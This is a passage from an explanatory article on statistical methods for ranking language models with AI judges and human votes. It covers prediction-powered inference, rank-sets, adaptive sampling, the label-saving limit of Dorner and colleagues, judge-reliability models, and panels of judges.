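|---|---|
| 60% | 208 |
| 67% | 225 |
| 80% | 313 |
| 85% | 392 |
| 90% | 556 |

The best judges in Frick and colleagues' test predicted about two-thirds of Arena's votes. At that accuracy, adding a judge's predictions would reduce the number of votes needed to establish a 10-point lead only from 4,600 to about 4,100. Better judges may not help much more, because individual votes vary so much. Suppose voters split 70 to 30 on every prompt, with each model favored on half the prompts. Even a judge that predicted the exact split for every prompt would make 200 votes only as informative as 238 votes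 without a judge.

### Ranking models this way

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied the correction to five image-recognition networks, using each network's confidence in its answers as the judge. This made a set of human labels as informative as a set about 50% larger. The version with a tuned λ also ordered the networks much more accurately than either the labels alone or the full correction. The same paper adapts the method to battles between language models and fits Bradley–Terry strengths. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, object that the intervals around those strengths are wide and overlap.

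Chatzi and colleagues instead estimate each model's average win rate and report a rank-set, the range of places the model could hold. Among twelve models, for example, one that is clearly worse than three others and clearly better than five has a rank-set of 4 to 7. With enough data, the method guarantees a chosen probability, such as 95%, that every model's true rank is in its rank-set.

They tested it on Chatbot Arena battles between 12 models. In the main test, the judge gave verdicts on 6,336 battles, and the method used human votes on only 990 of them, or 15 for each pair of models. They compared the results with rank-sets from human votes on all 6,336.

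Rank-sets based on GPT-4's verdicts alone were narrow but often wrong. For 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, the rank that appeared most often in these sets differed from the human rank. After correction with the 990 votes, that number fell to 3. Correcting the verdicts of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus also gave a better balance of width and accuracy than using the 990 votes alone, but Chatzi and colleagues don't report such a gain for GPT-3.5. If the judge is weak, using only the votes might work just as well.

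### When the site chooses which models to compare

These methods assume that battles are a random sample, but voting sites often choose pairs on purpose. A site may show new models more often to rate them quickly, or compare the leaders more often because their order is uncertain. Even so, on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's rank-set ran from 1 to 29.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) allow for this by weighting each vote by 1 divided by the chance that the site would show that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts 50 times, and one on a pair with a 20% chance counts five times. Their method, PP-Rank, applies the same weights to the gaps between human votes and judge verdicts.

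They tested PP-Rank on ten models, with 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge evaluated. The site mostly compared the five leading models. The ordinary tuned correction's 90% intervals almost never contained the true gap for at least one pair of models. PP-Rank's intervals contained it at least 88% of the time for every pair, and its squared error was 36% lower than that of weighted votes alone.

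In a separate test, the researchers counted how often the data were enough to establish which model was best. Votes on randomly chosen pairs were enough in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs that could settle the question raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

A reward model replaced human voters in these tests. It scored both answers, so the same pair always got the same vote. Real voters disagree with one another, so the judge would probably help less on a real site.

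Sargent and colleagues also prove that a site must keep collecting votes even with a good judge. If the chance of showing a pair falls toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual speed unless the judge reproduces every individual vote, which is impossible when voters disagree. A good judge lets the site show expensive models less often, though. In a simulation with four models, a judge that knew the exact preference probabilities cut the cost of running the models by 53% at the same precision. A judge halfway between that one and an uninformative one cut it by only 14%.

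### At most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no correction of this kind can save more than half the labels. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Every answer has a true score of 1 or 0, and so does the judge's verdict on it.
- The labeled answers are a random sample. The number of additional judge verdicts is unlimited.
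- The estimate is right on average whatever the judge's error rates are, and it uses only the scores, not the text of the prompts.
- The judge's verdict matches the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right. If b is the model's accuracy, the judge's agreement with the truth lies between 0.5 and b.

Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao inequality, a general lower bound on the variance of an unbiased estimate, to show that no unbiased method does better than the formula with the best λ. Such a method can therefore multiply the value of the labels by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²). They then need to show that ρ² is at most one half.

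Replace each of the judge's verdicts with r, the probability that an answer with that verdict is really right. This can't weaken the correlation with the truth. Let M be the average of r(1 − r), which is the mean squared error of r as a prediction of the true score. Then

ρ² = 1 − M / (b(1 − b))

If someone guessed "right" with probability r and "wrong" otherwise, the guess would be mistaken with probability 2r(1 − r), or 2M on average. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the model, this error rate is at least the model's own, so 2M ≥ 1 − b. Putting that into the formula gives

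ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2

The multiplier is therefore at most 2b, which is never more than 2. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a test that needs 1,000 labels without a judge needs at least 556 with one. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the same test needs at least 833 labels with a judge.

A strong model and a strong judge illustrate the limit. In 100 answers, a model with 95% accuracy makes 5 mistakes and a judge with 95% agreement makes 5 errors, so the judge makes as many errors as there are mistakes to find. A judge that marked every answer correct would also have 95% agreement, but it would provide no information.

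Real savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier for leading models of 2024 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when flagship models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The multiplier rose when Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, but it stayed below 2 when the model being judged was the stronger Claude 3.5.

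### Models stronger than every judge

A newly released model may be better than any available judge. In that case, the limit means that a laboratory can't replace most of its expert labels. It also can't reuse the correction from an older model without further assumptions, because the judge's bias may differ between the two models.

Leaving out the correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy supplies the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions, and two new models are right wherever the judge is right. A model with 85% accuracy matches the key on the 80% of questions the judge got right and on the 15% where both are wrong, so it scores 95%. A model with 95% accuracy scores 85%, because it disagrees with the key on the 15% of questions where it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models also miss some questions the judge gets right, but the order of the top ten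 models still changed a great deal when Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of MMLU questions, supplied the key.

When votes are the reference, b is the model's win rate, and the assumption about the judge often fails. For example, a leading model might win 60% of its battles while the judge agrees with 67% of the votes. In that case, a more general version of the theorem allows a multiplier of up to 2.4. Few laboratories would come near that limit, because the variability of the votes restricts the gain more than the theorem does. When the models are evenly matched, a judge with 67% agreement increases the effective number of votes by only about an eighth.

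The limit does not apply in several settings. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as when software runs a program against tests. If the judge makes a tenth as many errors as the model, the multiplier can be as high as 20. A specialized judge trained on abundant labels may be that accurate, and so may a flagship model assessing small, cheap ones.

Dividing the questions by subject does not help much, even though a judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude, the stronger model, the multiplier stayed below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects.

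### Borrowing labels from older models

A laboratory can also avoid labeling the new model's answers if it assumes that the judge errs on new models much as it did on old ones. The conformal intervals of Kargi and Salinas depend on this assumption. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) develops it for any quantity that a researcher estimates from synthetic data, with intervals that can shift as well as widen.

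Suppose a judge gives a new model a win rate of 60%, with a margin of 1 point for random error. On most older models, the human win rate was 2 to 9 points lower than the judge's. The interval for the new model's human win rate then runs from 59 − 9 = 50% to 61 − 2 = 59%. An interval centered on 60% would have to extend up to about 70% to reach down to 50%, although the judge has rarely underestimated the human win rate.

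If the 1-point margin fails 5% of the time and the range of past gaps fails 10% of the time, the combined interval fails at most 15% of the time. Tan and Zrnic aimed for that rate in a test on survey answers that a GPT model wrote in the role of American voters. Intervals that treated those answers as if voters had given them missed the true averages. When the researchers learned the gaps from 33 questions in an earlier wave of the survey, their intervals covered the true averages at the intended rate.

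### Ranking with no human labels

Without any labels, a laboratory can only compare judges with one another. Researchers had already faced a similar problem with paid annotators. In 2013, the Crowd-BT method added a measure of each annotator's honesty to the Bradley–Terry model to account for people who gave random or reversed answers.

*Ranking Large Language Models without ground truth* (Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models that judge one another in groups of three. One of its algorithms gives each model a reputation based on how often it wins, then uses that reputation to weight the model's verdicts as a judge. This assumes that models that write good answers also judge well, and the method offers no statistical way to tell which differences in rank are real.

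Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate each judge's reliability separately from its skill as a writer. Their model gives every competitor i a strength sᵢ, as usual, and every judge k a reliability γₖ above zero:

P(i beats j, according to judge k) = σ(γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

When two models differ in strength by 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks the stronger one 88% of the time, compared with 62% for a judge with γ = 0.5 and 51% for a judge with γ = 0.05. If every judge has γ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

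The software finds the strengths and reliabilities that make all the verdicts most likely. If one judge picks A over B in 88% of battles and another in 62%, then γ(s_A − s_B) is 2 for the first judge and 0.5 for the second, so the first is four times as reliable. The verdicts alone can't determine the scale, because doubling every strength and halving every reliability would leave the predictions unchanged. The method therefore requires the reliabilities to multiply to 1, which gives γ = 2 for the first judge, γ = 0.5 for the second, and a strength gap of 1.

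With many models, a judge gets a high γ if it often picks the models that the fitted ranking places higher. A judge that picks at random, or whose preferences conflict with that ranking, gets a γ near zero and hardly affects the result. Because the ranking comes mostly from judges with high γ, the method in effect gives more weight to judges that clearly agree with one another.

This is why the method fails when judges share errors. Suppose users prefer A, but B writes longer answers. Four judges are biased toward longer answers and pick B in 70% of battles, while a fifth doesn't have this bias and picks A in 60%. The best fit ranks B first and gives the fifth judge a γ near zero, so the only judge that agrees with users has almost no effect on the ranking. Xu and colleagues warn that γ doesn't measure correctness, and they leave correlated errors to future work.

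### How well it works

On Chatbot Arena data with 20 models and ten judges, the weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the human ranking, compared with 0.970 when every judge counted equally. The squared differences in position add up to 6 with the weights and 40 without them. Swapping three pairs of neighboring models would produce a total of 6.

Xu and colleagues also point out that weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first. It scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, but each score had an interval of about ±0.21, so the two were tied.

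The paper reports that weighting made the intervals on these data about 5% narrower on average. But weighting also moved the scores closer together, and for a ranking, an interval's width matters only relative to the gaps between models' scores. With weights, the average interval covers 20% of the range from the best model's score to the worst, compared with 14% without them. The unweighted intervals may be too narrow, though. In simulations with judges of unequal reliability, they contained the true score less often than they should have, and more data made this worse.

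Weighting helps most when a panel has a few good judges and many poor ones. Xu and colleagues built a panel of two judges they considered strong and six they considered weaker. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with their reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The two strong judges got the highest reliabilities, 3.5 and 2.9, but Qwen 3 235B, which they had considered weaker, got 2.8. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output got only 0.05. The reference ranking came from applying the same weighting method to all the judges, so this test shows that a small panel can reproduce a larger panel's ranking, but it doesn't show that people would agree with either.

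### Models that judge one another

*Decentralized Arena* (2026) has every model on the leaderboard judge the others, so that no single company's judge decides the order. In its best result, with 66 models, its rankings had a 97% correlation with human judgments. That is close to the results of Xu and colleagues' method on Arena data, but the two projects used different models and tests.

UDA (unsupervised debiasing alignment) adjusts the ratings instead of the weights. It keeps a separate set of Elo ratings for each judge, and a small neural network changes how far each verdict moves them. The network learns to make the judges' ratings agree, without using human votes. UDA reduced the spread between judges' ratings by up to 63.4% and raised the average correlation with human judgments by 24.7%.

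The smaller spread is weak evidence of better ratings, because the network was trained to produce it. The higher correlation with human judgments is more informative, and would be expected if most of a judge's errors are not shared with other judges and the consensus is better than the average judge. But if every judge overrates a model by 40 points, so does the consensus, and pulling the judges toward it doesn't correct the error.

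### When a panel beats its best judge

A panel works best when its judges are about equally good and make different mistakes. If three judges are each right in 70% of battles and their errors are independent, the majority is right in 78%. If instead all three are wrong together in 20% of battles and err independently in the rest, each can still be right in 70% overall, but the majority is right in only 77%. Adding more such judges could never raise that above 80%.

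Weak judges can also make a panel less accurate than its best judge. If one judge is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors, the majority is right only 74% of the time. Weighting the votes so that the strong judge overrules the other two would prevent this loss, but the panel would then do no better than the strong judge alone. The panel in Han and Kim's test had both problems, and the majority vote of its five judges ranked models less accurately than either of the two best judges.

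Averaging several judges can give an accurate leaderboard if their biases toward particular models cancel. Suppose three companies' judges each add 6 points to their own company's win rate and subtract 3 from each of the others. The average of the three judges then gives the correct win rates. A Claude judge and a GPT judge might offset each other in the same way for the laboratory's versions 3 and 4, which were trained on Claude's and GPT's answers. Averaging would not remove a preference for long answers that both judges share.

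The laboratory needs human votes to find out which case it is in. Suppose the panel and its best judge disagree on 20% of battles, and the panel is right on 60% of those. The panel is then 4 points more accurate, but the laboratory would need about 480 votes for a 95% interval around that gain to exclude zero. With only 200 votes, it can treat the panel's average as a single judge, as Sargent and colleagues did with ten judges, and use λ to set how much that average counts.
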